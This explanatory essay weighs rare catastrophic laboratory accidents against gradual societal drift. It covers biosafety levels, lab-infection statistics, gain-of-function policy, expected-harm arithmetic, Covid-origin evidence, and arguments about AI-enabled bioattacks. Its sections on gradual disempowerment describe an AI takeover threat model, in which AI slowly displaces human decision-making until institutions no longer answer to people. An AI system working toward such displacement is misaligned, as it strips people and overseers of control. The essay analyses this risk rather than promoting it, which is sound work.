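# Accidental Biological Catastrophe and Gradual Drift: Comparing a Rare, Severe Danger with a Slow One

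## What is being compared: biological accidents, gradual drift and risk

A biological accident is an unintended release of, or exposure to, a harmful biological agent, caused by people or systems that aren't trying to do harm. Most accidents injure nobody or infect one laboratory worker, but an accident with an agent that spreads from person to person could start a pandemic. Gradual drift is a slow, cumulative change in society that ends in severe loss without any single disastrous event. Researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) worry about both. AI may create more opportunities for accidents by increasing the amount of biological work and the number of people doing it. It may also gradually take over the work and the decisions through which people now influence their economies and governments. Money and political attention are limited, so people who take both dangers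 seriously disagree about which should get more.

The comparison is awkward because different fields study the two dangers. Microbiologists and public health officials study accidents, while economists, political theorists and AI researchers write about drift. The two groups use words such as "accident", "drift" and "risk" in different senses, and they measure harm in different units.

### Natural outbreaks, accidents and deliberate release

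A dangerous outbreak can begin by accident, through deliberate release, or in nature, for instance when a disease passes from animals to humans. *Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024), a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, traces the accidental and deliberate routes and finds that they share many steps. Both start with an idea and proceed through planning, buying materials and physical work with the agent, and the underlying science is the same. They differ in how the agent leaves containment. An attacker disperses it, whereas in a research accident it escapes through a spill, a needle puncture, an animal bite, a procedural error or an equipment failure. In either case, the infection may then stop with the first person or spread further, and health authorities need surveillance, tests and medicines.

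One laboratory can therefore be a source of both kinds of outbreak. A technician may catch a virus from a sample, and a colleague with a key may steal the same sample. Biosafety covers the precautions against accidents, while biosecurity covers those against theft, unauthorised access and deliberate release. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) make much the same distinction between accidental harm from legitimate research and deliberate or unauthorised acts.

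Precautions against accidents and deliberate misuse overlap in practice. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* notes that an inventory of dangerous materials makes theft harder and keeps untrained people away from them, while reporting near misses improves safety and can expose work that breaks the rules. It also counts accidents inside illicit weapons programmes as laboratory accidents. These are borderline cases, because the staff intend eventual harm but nobody chose the release.

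### Laboratories and the agents they handle

A laboratory's biosafety level (BSL) is its containment grade, from 1 to 4. According to Boston University's *Biosafety Levels*, BSL-1 is for well-understood agents that do not consistently cause disease in healthy adults, and staff usually work at an open bench. BSL-2 is for moderate hazards and adds restricted access, with enclosed equipment for any procedure that could create splashes or an infectious mist. BSL-3 is for agents that can cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled. BSL-4 is for dangerous and exotic agents that threaten life, and staff handle them in sealed cabinets or wear positive-pressure suits.

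The grade alone does not show how risky the work is. WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020) warns against determining a laboratory's level solely from the agent it handles, because the procedure and the competence of the staff matter too. The four levels do not measure pandemic danger either. They are defined largely by how ill the agent could make an exposed person and how it would reach that person, and a disease can kill a laboratory worker without spreading far through a city.

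A laboratory-acquired infection is one that a person catches through work in a laboratory, whether or not it spreads further. WHO includes infections that investigators can reasonably attribute to such work, so any count depends partly on judgement. WHO uses "incident" for an event that exposes staff or releases an agent, or could have done so, whether or not it causes harm, and "accident" for an event that does cause harm. Many biological accidents, in the broad sense of unintended exposures, are only incidents under these definitions, so two tallies of "accidents" may cover different kinds of events.

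A potential pandemic pathogen is one that experts think could spread widely among humans and cause serious disease. In 2017 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) limited the term to pathogens likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. The 2024 US policy lowered the second requirement to moderate to severe disease, in the wording that UCF's *Category 2* (2025) reproduces for researchers at the University of Central Florida. Natural pathogens can qualify. The 2024 policy had a separate category for enhanced pathogens, which experiments had made more transmissible, more virulent or better able to evade existing immunity. Any estimate based on the number of laboratories working on potential pandemic pathogens depends on which definition it uses.

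Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger traits. The dispute concerns only research that could make a pathogen more dangerous. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which superseded the 2024 policy in July, prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. Research meets this definition if it seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility or resistance to treatment, and could cause significant negative consequences for society. Work that could lead to one of the outcomes, but without a substantial risk of doing so, may still receive funding after review by an independent body. Purely computational research is exempt unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next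 Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports that some infectious disease and biosafety experts fear the restrictions will weaken preparation for future outbreaks.

### Gradual drift and practical drift

An invented case shows what gradual drift could look like. A government lets an AI system draft decisions on welfare claims. Officials read every draft in the first year but only one in twenty by the fifth, because the system makes fewer mistakes than they do. Courts, banks, employers and other ministries adopt similar systems. After thirty years, few officials could decide a case without AI help, and most tax revenue comes from automated firms rather than from wages. Elections still take place, but politicians have little reason to listen to citizens whose labour and taxes the state no longer needs. Each step is legal, most are popular, and the harm cannot be traced to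 a single date.

Gradual disempowerment is the form of gradual drift in which humans lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government. People disagree about whether it is likely and whether it would be a catastrophe.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a "decisive" hypothesis, in which highly advanced AI causes one abrupt disaster, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken institutions until some event triggers a collapse beyond recovery. Gradual drift resembles the accumulative hypothesis in building slowly, but it need not end in collapse. A society in which people have lost their say might go on functioning smoothly, which is part of what makes the danger hard to see and measure.

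Practical drift is the slow departure of everyday work from an organisation's written safety rules. For example, laboratory staff who must check an airflow gauge every morning find that it never shows a fault, so they start checking it once a week, and later hardly at all, which shrinks the margin of safety. Despite its name, practical drift belongs on the accident side of the comparison, because it makes a biological accident more likely. It is a plausible cause, since a review cited by WHO found that human factors contributed to most of the recent laboratory-acquired infections, more often than engineering failures did. The contributing faults included ignored risk assessments and missing protective equipment.

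### Probability, severity and expected harm

"Risk" has several meanings, and arguments about it become confused when people mix them. Kasirzadeh lists four: an unwanted event, the cause of such an event, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its consequences. Somebody who calls a pandemic "a bigger risk" than drift may mean that it is more likely, that it would be worse, or that it is worse after accounting for its likelihood. WHO treats risk as a combination of likelihood and severity, and distinguishes it from hazard. For example, a vial of blood containing Ebola virus is a hazard, and the risk it poses depends on what people do with it.

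Annual probability is the chance that an event happens within one year. To turn it into a chance over a longer period one cannot simply multiply by the number of years. If the annual probability *p* stays constant and the years are independent, the chance of at least one event in *n* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

so an annual probability of 1% gives about 40% over fifty years, not 50%. Severity is the amount of harm if the event happens, in deaths or some other unit. Expected harm combines the two. It is the probability of each outcome multiplied by its harm, summed over all outcomes:

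expected harm = *p*₁*h*₁ + *p*₂*h*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*h*ₙ

The sum matters because accidents have many possible outcomes. The label "low-probability, high-severity", often applied to biological accidents, describes only the extreme end, or tail, of the range. GovAI describes laboratory accidents as frequent and usually of lower consequence. Suppose laboratories in an imaginary country have 200 infections a year, of which one in a hundred is fatal, making two expected deaths a year. Suppose each year also carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an escaped pathogen that kills two million people. That adds 2,000 expected deaths a year, so the tail accounts for 99.9% of the total, although in nearly every year the records would contain only the routine infections. Statisticians speak of a fat tail when extreme outcomes are common enough to dominate the average in this way. Safety records from ordinary years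 are then a poor guide to the size of the danger.

### Equal expected harm, different dangers

A second imaginary country has no risk of an epidemic, but a slow social change there causes 2,000 deaths every year.

| | Rare disaster | Steady loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in any one year | 1 in 1,000 | Certain |
| Deaths when it happens | 2,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 2,000 |
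| Expected deaths over 50 years | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Chance of no deaths in 50 years | About 95% | None |

The two countries face equal expected harm, but their governments have quite different problems. The steady loss shows up in the first year's statistics, while there will most likely be no sign of the disaster for half a century, and then it may arrive within weeks.

The first government also knows much less about the size of its risk than the second, which can get a roughly correct figure by counting its losses. Fifty years without a disaster is what one would expect at an annual probability of 1 in 1,000, but it would also be unsurprising at 1 in 200 (a 78% chance of no disaster) and nearly certain at 1 in 10,000. The expected harm is 10,000 deaths a year at 1 in 200 and 200 deaths a year at 1 in 10,000, a fiftyfold difference.

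The two dangers also differ in how reversible they are. A government that ends the steady loss after 25 years saves the 50,000 people who would have died in the next 25. Once an epidemic has killed two million people, the deaths cannot be undone, though the survivors may rebuild.

Real drift would probably be harder to deal with than this example suggests. Influence is harder to measure than deaths, so the warning could be faint or open to several readings. Reversal could also become more difficult with time. In the welfare case, officials could have taken the decisions back in the fifth year, but by the thirtieth, anyone who wanted to would lack the skills and perhaps the political power. A pandemic that leaves institutions standing might be easier to recover from in that respect. Whether such differences justify giving one danger more weight than its expected harm implies is partly an ethical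 question.

### Thresholds

Forecasters usually estimate how likely an event is to pass a chosen threshold, rather than estimating the whole range of outcomes. Common thresholds include more than 100,000 deaths, the death of 10% of humanity (over 800 million people today), and extinction. Covid-19 killed many millions of people, which is far above the first threshold but far below the second.

Risk estimates can be compared directly only if they use the same death threshold, period and causes. If one forecaster gives a 2% chance of an accidental pandemic that kills over 100,000 people and another gives a 0.1% chance of one that kills a tenth of humanity, they may agree completely. Every pandemic that passes the higher threshold also passes the lower one, so passing the lower one must be at least as likely. A chance per year also differs from a chance by the end of the century, and an estimate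 for all pandemics of human origin includes deliberate releases, so it doesn't give the probability of accidents alone.

Thresholds based on deaths also fit gradual drift badly, because people could lose their influence without dying. The usual solution is to ask whether drift could be an existential catastrophe, a term that covers both human extinction and a permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. Drift could cause the second without killing anyone. Some writers would still not call it a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who takes a catastrophe to be a single decisive event, not a series of events whose combined effect is bad. Under that definition, gradual drift is not a catastrophe however much it destroys, so a low estimate of "catastrophic" risk from drift may reflect how the estimator defines the word as much as what they expect to happen.

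## Four views of which danger should come first

People who rank these dangers tend to hold one of four positions. Some put laboratory accidents first. Others think that critics overstate the risk of accidents and that tighter rules would do more harm than good. Many who work on AI worry more about somebody releasing a pathogen on purpose, while others rank gradual drift above any outbreak. Some of these views are compatible, since a person can doubt the danger from accidents and still fear drift. The arguments come from separate disputes, one over virology funding and the other over AI policy, so people often don't address each other's arguments.

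### Accidents first

The case for putting accidents first has three premises. Because infections spread, a small mistake can cause great harm. Nobody can reverse a release once the infection has spread. And the people who do the risky work largely judge its safety themselves. If all three hold, a slip in one laboratory endangers people everywhere, and the safeguards against it are too weak.

A small error in a laboratory can do more damage than one in most other workplaces, because a contagious pathogen multiplies after it escapes. A forklift driver who drops a drum of solvent can spill only what is in the drum. But if each infected person infects two others, the tenth round of infection adds about 1,000 cases and the twentieth about a million, whether the first case came from a broken vial or a pinhole in a glove. Closing the laboratory at that stage doesn't help the people already ill or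 stop them from infecting others.

Alina Chan, a molecular biologist who has worked in a laboratory that engineers harmless viruses, argued for stricter control of virus research in the *New York Times* in August 2026. She writes that a virus that spreads easily can upend people's lives without being especially deadly. Her main complaint is that safety depends on individuals' judgement and good behaviour. In February 2025 *Cell* published a study in which virologists in China searched almost 1,000 stored bat samples for new coronaviruses and grew one that could infect human cells. They worked two containment levels below the one used for the deadliest pathogens. Prominent virologists called this inadequate for a virus that might infect people through the air. A spokesperson for *Cell* replied that such decisions belong to the lead scientist and the institution, and that the researchers had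 broken none of the journal's rules. Chan agrees with the spokesperson but objects to the rules themselves.

A month later, a worker at Fort Detrick, a US research site in Maryland, found a large hole in an airtight protective suit. Investigators concluded that someone had made it deliberately but could not determine who. They also found serious breaches of safety protocol that were unrelated to the apparent sabotage but would probably have stayed hidden without it. The laboratory closed for almost six months.

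Chan also thinks funding gives scientists the wrong incentives. In 2011 Francis Collins and Anthony Fauci, who then directed the US National Institutes of Health and its infectious disease institute, publicly defended experiments that had made a deadly bird flu more contagious in mammals. When such large funders endorse a line of work, scientists have a strong reason to pursue it.

She is not satisfied with the federal policy of July 2026, which bans funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. According to *New York Times Publishes Op-Ed Calling for Stronger Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research*, an article in the advocacy outlet The Defender, she objects that the policy does not fully cover privately funded research, that its review body cannot bind the funding agency, and that programmes that collect wild viruses can escape independent review. She wants an independent regulator,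 modelled partly on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, with power to stop experiments regardless of who funds them and to move the riskiest work away from cities. Without real supervision, she does not expect the rest of the century to "pass without a catastrophic lab leak". Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, told The Defender that he does not expect even another decade to pass without one unless dangerous gain-of-function research stops.

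Chan believes that Covid-19 probably escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, but intelligence agencies and scientific academies still disagree about this. She says her argument holds either way, because laboratories would still be hazardous even if the virus came from an animal market. That is true of her case for regulation, but her forecast depends more on where the virus came from. If Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory, one catastrophic accident has already happened, and the yearly probability can hardly be tiny. If it did not, she has to base the forecast on lesser events, such as the repeated escapes of SARS from high-containment laboratories, none of which became a pandemic.

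Chan's argument does not depend on AI. The Atlantic Council's *It’s not just misuse* (2026) links accidents to AI, arguing that accidental releases are already a serious vulnerability while AI-enabled biological research is expanding. GovAI also calls for more attention to accidents, arguing that assessments of AI's biological risks have so far dealt largely with intentional misuse.

### The risk of accidents is overstated

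Defenders of the research accept that accidents happen. They argue that most laboratory infections don't spread beyond the worker who caught them, that few laboratories do experiments capable of starting a pandemic, and that those experiments yield knowledge people will need to fight natural outbreaks. They conclude that broad restrictions would reduce the small risk of a laboratory accident but increase the larger risk from natural outbreaks.

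Both sides can use the same count of infections. Chan cites a 2024 review that found about 300 laboratory workers infected with the pathogens they were studying between 2000 and 2021, or roughly 14 a year. Because it relied on voluntary reports, the review called this figure the tip of the iceberg. Chan concludes that accidents are more common than the records suggest. A defender can answer that nobody has shown that any of the 300 infections started a pandemic, and that hidden infections strengthen the point. If the true number is ten times as high, accidents are ten times as frequent, but the share that lead to a pandemic is a tenth as large, because a pandemic would not have gone unnoticed, so the estimated number of pandemics stays the same.

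Chan herself says that most pathogen research benefits society and that only a small part of it could cause a pandemic. She also counts at least 53 BSL-4 laboratories in 22 countries, and many more that do dangerous work at lower biosafety levels. Those totals don't show how many laboratories perform the disputed experiments, so a defender can accept them and still say the problem is small.

W. Ian Lipkin, an epidemiologist, and Baruch Fischhoff, who studies how people judge risk, made the fullest recent case for the benefits of gain-of-function research in a *Baltimore Sun* commentary of August 2026. Wain-Hobson, a critic of risky virology, quotes the commentary at length to rebut it. Lipkin and Fischhoff describe the research as the study of how genetic changes make microbes more or less virulent, and call the resulting knowledge "essential to detecting, preventing and treating potentially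 pandemic diseases". They point to lethal outbreaks of mpox, Andes virus and Bundibugyo virus since the Covid-19 emergency ended in May 2023, and expect more, whether from nature, laboratories or "evildoers". They also warn that a halt would be hard to undo, because staff disperse, specimens die and expertise disappears when laboratories close.

The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch explained the reasoning behind the claim in an interview with Persuasion. Viruses mutate constantly as they spread, and defenders think scientists can use the changes they produce in the laboratory to learn which changes may later arise in nature. Lipsitch himself is unsure that findings about one virus generalise to others.

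Wain-Hobson objects that Lipkin and Fischhoff fail to distinguish gain-of-function research in general from the dangerous kind, which is all the new policy restricts. He asks for one example of a diagnostic test, drug or vaccine that came from the dangerous kind. Chan knows of no vaccine or treatment in use today that needed it. This is a serious gap in the defence but not a complete refutation, because defenders also claim that the research provides early warning. Settling that claim would require knowing whether health authorities have used such experiments to spot a threat they would otherwise have missed.

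Who should judge safety is a separate dispute. Lipkin and Fischhoff say that American scientists must show great benefits and rigorous safety plans, which other scientists and safety experts then review. They concede that not every country has procedures as rigorous. They also say that researchers have a strong personal incentive to get things right, since they are the ones in the laboratory. The American Society for Microbiology's *Nearer the Bench Than the Beltway* reports a similar position from Dave Franz and James Le Duc, who each once ran a high-containment institution. They argued that the leaders of research organisations, not government agents, should be responsible for safety. Researchers' personal incentive is real but incomplete, because a short cut that could infect the researcher could also start an epidemic, and most of that risk falls on other people.

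The virologist Angela Rasmussen (2026), in *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons*, defends her field through satire, retelling security breaches at AI companies as if they were virus leaks. A virus escapes from "Lab 1" and infects a competitor, another reaches Europe, and the lab admits it only because the victims are about to report it. "Lab 2" has its own leaks and boasts of viruses too dangerous to show outside a small circle. After each episode, an imagined member of the public asks with growing alarm why nobody outside the labs is in charge. Rasmussen says that real virology is subject to institutional, local, federal and sometimes international rules, and does not permit catastrophic risks.

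Her comparison is a fair criticism of double standards at AI companies that warn about biology, but it is a weaker reply to Chan. Chan objects that no binding standard covers all the research that could cause a catastrophe, and that researchers and their funding agencies set and enforce the existing standards. Chan does not deny that virologists have rules, and a field could have both problems even if it were supervised far better than the AI industry.

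### Deliberate release first

People who put deliberate release first argue that if AI supplies the skill to carry one out, the worst outbreaks are more likely to come from malice than from error. Deliberate releases have been rare because few people have both the motive and the skill. But an attacker can choose an agent for the harm it would do, whereas an accident involves whatever agent a laboratory happens to be handling, and most of those would not spread far. An attacker who has access can also work around the filters, suits and procedures that exist to stop accidents.

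Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in his 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology" that AI could supply the skill that would-be attackers lack. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes his warning that a rented AI "gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". He suspects there are many such people and that, if they have an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it". He also worries that AI could help people who already have expertise cause destruction on a larger scale.

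The claim that someone will attack "sooner or later" is about probability. The formula for the chance of at least one disaster over many years also gives the chance that at least one person among many will act. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 people could carry out an attack and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of trying in a given year. The chance of at least one attempt is then about 10% a year and 63% over a decade. If AI raised the number of capable people to 100,000, the chance would be 63% in a single year, even though no individual had become more likely to try. These results depend heavily on the number of capable people and each person's chance of trying, and nobody has measured either.

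David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that people should first ask why there is so little terrorism. His answer is that most people do not want to commit it, and the few who do seldom have the biological expertise and resources. There is little historical evidence that intent produces the largest outbreaks. Smallpox killed an estimated five to eight million Aztecs in 1519 and 1520 without anyone planning it. In 1763 a British commander did plan to infect Native Americans with smallpox, but it is unclear how many of the roughly one hundred people who died in Ohio Country that year were victims of the plan. These cases can't settle the matter, however, because Amodei fears people with abilities that no eighteenth-century officer had.

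How much ability AI adds is disputed. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, written by a bioengineering researcher for War on the Rocks, argues that AI tools already beat experts at certain design tasks and let moderately skilled people alter existing viruses in dangerous ways, but cannot invent a virus from nothing. It adds that anyone who wanted to make a virus would still need materials from suppliers. The article rejects both the prediction that AI will invent a virus capable of ending civilisation and the claim of some biologists that AI will add nothing to what the best human experts can do.

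Accidents and attacks are also less distinct than the argument from intent implies. Wain-Hobson points out that the scientists behind the bird flu experiments could have selected a harmless strain to show that such viruses can become contagious, but they chose a harmful one. An escape from a laboratory doing that kind of work would be accidental, but somebody would have selected the agent for its dangerous traits. GovAI agrees with the usual view that misuse is rarer than accidents but often more severe. Enhanced pathogens are the main reason to doubt that this pattern holds for the most severe events, because a single release, accidental or deliberate, could start a pandemic.

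### Gradual drift first

People who put gradual drift first do so mainly because it requires neither a mistake, as an accident does, nor someone who intends harm, as an attack does. Jan Kulveit and colleagues, among others, have argued that humans could lose their influence even if no AI system ever made a sudden bid for power.

The argument extends the invented welfare case to a whole society. All kinds of organisations hand over work and decisions, each for its own good reasons, until institutions no longer need the people they serve. The loss of influence is spread over so many decisions that no single one causes alarm before the loss is hard to reverse. Precautions against accidents and attacks would not affect this process, so on this view drift should have priority while people can still change course.

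Sensible choices could add up to a bad result. Suppose 1,000 organisations can each gain one unit of benefit by replacing their human decision-makers with AI, but every organisation loses 0.002 units with each replacement because the public's control over society weakens a little. An organisation that switches gains 1 and loses only 0.002 through its own choice, so all of them switch. Each then gains 1 but loses 2 from the 1,000 replacements combined, and all are worse off than when they started. An organisation that held out would do worse still, since it would bear almost the same loss without the gain.

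In this example everybody could know exactly what was happening and still not stop. Drift may well pass unnoticed, as proponents of the drift argument fear, but the argument depends instead on people being unable to agree to hold back, or to enforce an agreement if they make one. A sceptic would dispute this, since governments have often restrained competition that left everyone worse off, for example through labour law and pollution limits. Proponents can reply that those restraints came from publics that had votes and labour to bargain with, and that they expect people to lose this influence.

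Chan can point to infected workers and a damaged suit as evidence about accidents, but people who warn about gradual drift have to reason from incentives and partial historical parallels, because no society has yet gone through the whole process they describe. The probability of drift is therefore hard to estimate, but that is no reason to assume it is low.

### Questions that divide the four views

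Even people who agreed on everything that has happened so far could rank the dangers differently. Their disagreements come down to six questions.

1. How often do accidents happen, and how often could one start a pandemic? Published estimates of the chance of an accidental infection or escape at a high-containment laboratory differ more than a thousandfold. Chan's position needs a figure well above the bottom of that range, and Lipkin and Fischhoff's is easier to defend near it.

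2. What does AI change? It might multiply accidents by increasing the amount of laboratory work, or give more people the ability to attack. Those who fear drift need neither effect, only that AI take over ordinary work and decisions. If AI progress stalled, their case would suffer most, while Chan's would lose almost nothing.

3. How severe could an outbreak be? A pandemic on the scale of Covid-19 would be a disaster from which societies recover. Someone who thinks that an escaped or engineered pathogen could end civilisation has a much stronger reason to put biology first, even at a low probability.

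4. Can gradual drift be a catastrophe? The answer depends partly on values, and partly on how institutions would treat people they no longer needed.

5. How should small probabilities count? Two people may both put the chance of a very deadly accident at 1 in 1,000 a year and disagree about whether to act on expected harm alone, to give extra weight to the worst case, or to discount a figure that rests on so little evidence.

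6. Must effort be divided at all? Some biosafety measures also make theft and misuse harder, and the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses, which the War on the Rocks article calls the cornerstone of defence, would help whatever the source of the outbreak. It is less obvious what a laboratory inspector could do about gradual drift, but it is also unclear that the inspector's salary would otherwise have gone towards preventing it.

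## How often laboratory accidents happen and how often one could start a pandemic

A laboratory accident can start a pandemic only if several things go wrong in succession. Usually a worker has to be exposed to the pathogen and become infected. The worker must then leave the building before anyone notices, infect people outside, and set off an outbreak that health authorities fail to contain. A broken filter or a leaking pipe can also release a pathogen directly outdoors. The chance of a pandemic is the chance of the first step multiplied by the chance of each later step, given that the earlier steps have happened.

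Researchers can estimate the early steps from incident reports, which are incomplete but numerous. They have at most two cases of the last step, both disputed, so they estimate it mainly from models.

### From incidents to infections

Canada has unusually good figures because its laboratories must report incidents by law. Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues (2024), in *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins*, counted 928 reported events between 2016 and 2022, of which 361 were confirmed exposures. El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues (2022), in *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021*, describe only nine exposures that led to infections. The two periods differ by a year, but together the figures suggest about one infection for every 35 exposures. *Salmonella* and *E. coli*, common causes of food poisoning, accounted for six of the nine cases, and neither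 is a plausible source of a pandemic.

The American figures are similar. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories sent the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) 639 reports of releases of "select agents", the dangerous pathogens and toxins that the US government regulates most closely. Eleven of them involved infections. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013) says that nobody died and none of the infected workers passed the disease on.

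*Human error in high-biocontainment labs* (Klotz, 2019) attributes 79% of 749 select-agent incidents to human error, along with 67% of 128 incidents that laboratories reported to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Klotz, a fellow at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, concludes that better buildings cannot remove the risk. He also describes how containment fails completely when staff mistakenly believe they have killed a pathogen and send live samples to a laboratory with weaker precautions. One US defence laboratory sent live anthrax bacteria to almost 200 other laboratories over 12 years in this way.

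No worldwide reporting system exists, so anyone who wants a global count has to search journals and news reports. Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues did this in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (*Lancet Microbe*, 2023), the source of Chan's figure of about 300 infections. They found 94 reports describing 309 infected people, 51 pathogens and eight deaths. They also found 16 accidental escapes of pathogens from laboratories.

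An infection appears in that total only if somebody recognised it, traced it to a laboratory and published the case, so countries that publish more will look more dangerous. The review also lacks data on how many people worked with each pathogen and for how long, so nobody can calculate a rate from its 309 infections. Blacksell and colleagues acknowledge that relying on public information biases their results, and they call for formal global reporting.

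A later review by Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, extended the period to 2024 and found 712 infections in 250 reports. Three more years can hardly explain such a large increase, so much of it probably comes from a wider search that found infections missed earlier. Only 276 of the 712 infections came from research laboratories. Clinical laboratories, which test samples from patients, matter for the safety of their staff, but they do not do the disputed experiments. Even the longer list is probably incomplete. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* describes every earlier catalogue as incomplete, partly because the case studies behind them depend on people reporting their own accidents.

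### Leaving the laboratory and spreading outside

The danger to the public comes mainly from infected workers who do not know they were exposed, since those who know can stay at home and take medicine. Klotz examined 11 infections in the NIH reports that had initially gone undetected or unreported. In eight of them, neither the workers nor their institutions ever found out how the infection happened. Spill procedures do not help a worker who never noticed a spill. However, *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific* reports that many experts consider the risk of escape low where governments regulate laboratories well and enforce the rules.

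Whether an escaped pathogen spreads depends heavily on which pathogen it is. R₀ is the average number of people whom one case infects in a population without immunity. An outbreak dies out if R₀ is below 1, and it may die out by chance even if R₀ is above 1, since the first patient may infect nobody.

Merler and colleagues used a computer model to estimate how often authorities could contain an escaped influenza virus. They simulated the population of the Netherlands person by person, with households, schools and workplaces, starting with one infected laboratory worker in Rotterdam. They counted the outbreak as contained if it ended within five months with fewer than 1,000 cases. When nobody intervened, an outbreak followed in about 25% of simulations at an R₀ of 1.1 and in more than 80% at an R₀ above 2.

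They then added a fast response in which authorities closed the laboratory, quarantined the households of its staff, traced contacts and shut 90% of schools within 30 kilometres for three weeks. With these measures, the chance of an outbreak fell below 10% for viruses with an R₀ under 1.5, and most contained escapes involved only about three infections. The 2009 pandemic flu had an R₀ of roughly 1.2 to 1.6. The response often failed when the R₀ was 1.8 or higher, the level of the 1918 flu.

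For the more transmissible viruses in the model, the chance that nobody detected the escape was about 5% if investigators could find 60% of infected close contacts, and about 15% if they could find only 40%. For an R₀ below 1.5, an escape in rural Wales was three to five times less likely to cause an outbreak than one in London. The model left out vaccines and antiviral drugs, which might improve the odds, but its standard scenario assumed that authorities would need only three days from the first warning to trace the infections to the laboratory and act. They would need longer if the laboratory hid the accident or failed to recognise it.

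### Known and suspected escapes

The 1977 influenza outbreak is the only pandemic before Covid-19 that many researchers suspect began with a human mistake. An H1N1 strain that had disappeared two decades earlier returned in China and the Soviet Union and spread around the world, mostly among people too young to have immunity. It was almost identical to strains from about 1950, although a virus circulating in nature would have changed a lot by then. Most likely, somebody had kept it in a freezer. It may have escaped from a laboratory or come from a trial of a live vaccine that researchers had not weakened enough. Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, argues that the episode reveals little about modern high-containment laboratories, because researchers in the 1970s used limited containment and tested live strains on people.

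In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk after staff failed to replace a filter. More than 60 people died. Anthrax does not normally pass between people, so the outbreak could not spread beyond the people exposed to the release.

SARS spreads between people, and after the 2003 epidemic ended it escaped from laboratories six times: once in Singapore, once in Taiwan and four times from a single laboratory in Beijing. The Taiwan laboratory had BSL-4 containment. In Singapore, health officials traced 84 contacts of the infected worker, quarantined 25 of them and found no further infections. In Beijing in 2004, researchers who had handled incompletely inactivated samples infected other people, one of whom died. Health workers stopped all of these outbreaks, but influenza would be harder to stop because people may spread it without ever feeling ill, whereas patients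 with SARS rarely infect others before they have symptoms.

The record for smallpox is similar. Between 1963 and 1978, travellers brought four cases into Britain, while three escapes from two accredited laboratories caused at least 80 cases and three deaths.

Other large escapes involved diseases that threaten animals more than people. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus leaked from a defective waste pipe at Pirbright in England, and construction vehicles carried contaminated mud to a nearby farm. Farmers and officials culled 1,578 animals, at an estimated cost of £200 million. In 2019 a factory in Lanzhou, China, that made brucellosis vaccine for livestock used expired disinfectant on its waste gases. Live bacteria drifted over the neighbourhood, and more than 10,000 people later tested positive. Brucellosis rarely spreads between people, so these infections did not become an epidemic.

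### The origin of Covid-19

Whether Covid-19 belongs on this list is unsettled. The best evidence for a natural origin comes from the Huanan market in Wuhan. Michael Worobey and colleagues mapped the homes of people who fell ill in December 2019 and found that the homes clustered around the market, even those of patients with no known link to it. Investigators also found the virus on surfaces in the part of the market where traders sold live mammals, and some of those samples contained genetic material from raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus. SARS had reached people through the same kind of trade in 2002. But officials cleared the market before anyone tested its live mammals, and surface samples cannot show whether an animal infected the people there or the people brought the virus in.

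Supporters of a research origin point out that the outbreak began in a city with a leading laboratory for SARS-related coronaviruses, more than 1,000 kilometres from the area where the closest natural relatives of the Covid-19 virus live. In 2018 that laboratory and its American partners applied for funding to modify SARS-related coronaviruses, and the Covid-19 virus has a feature of the kind they proposed to add. Tests on more than 80,000 animal samples from across China have not found the virus. But nobody has shown that the laboratory had the virus, or a close enough ancestor, before the outbreak.

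In *Bayesian Comparison of Covid Origins Hypotheses*, the physicist Weissman (2026) tries to combine the evidence numerically. He begins by estimating how likely each origin was before anyone knew where the outbreak would start. This family of viruses had caused one natural outbreak in about 20 years, so he puts the yearly chance at 1 in 20. For a research accident, he multiplies the chances that the work went ahead, that it produced a highly transmissible virus, and that the virus leaked, and gets about 1 in 140. At this stage a natural origin is seven times as likely. He then estimates an 80% chance that an outbreak would begin in Wuhan if research caused it, and a 1% chance if it was natural. That multiplies the odds by 80, making research about 11 times as likely as a natural origin, or five times after he allows for uncertainty in the starting odds. The absence of an animal host shifts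 his odds further toward research.

The calculation's weak point is the 1% figure, which is roughly Wuhan's share of the urban population of the countries where these viruses live. If the true figure were 10%, the odds before any allowance for uncertainty would fall from 11:1 to about even. Weissman thinks Wuhan was, if anything, a less likely place than its population suggests, because it had a small share of the wildlife trade. People who find the market evidence convincing would reject the premise that the early cases at the market are a coincidence.

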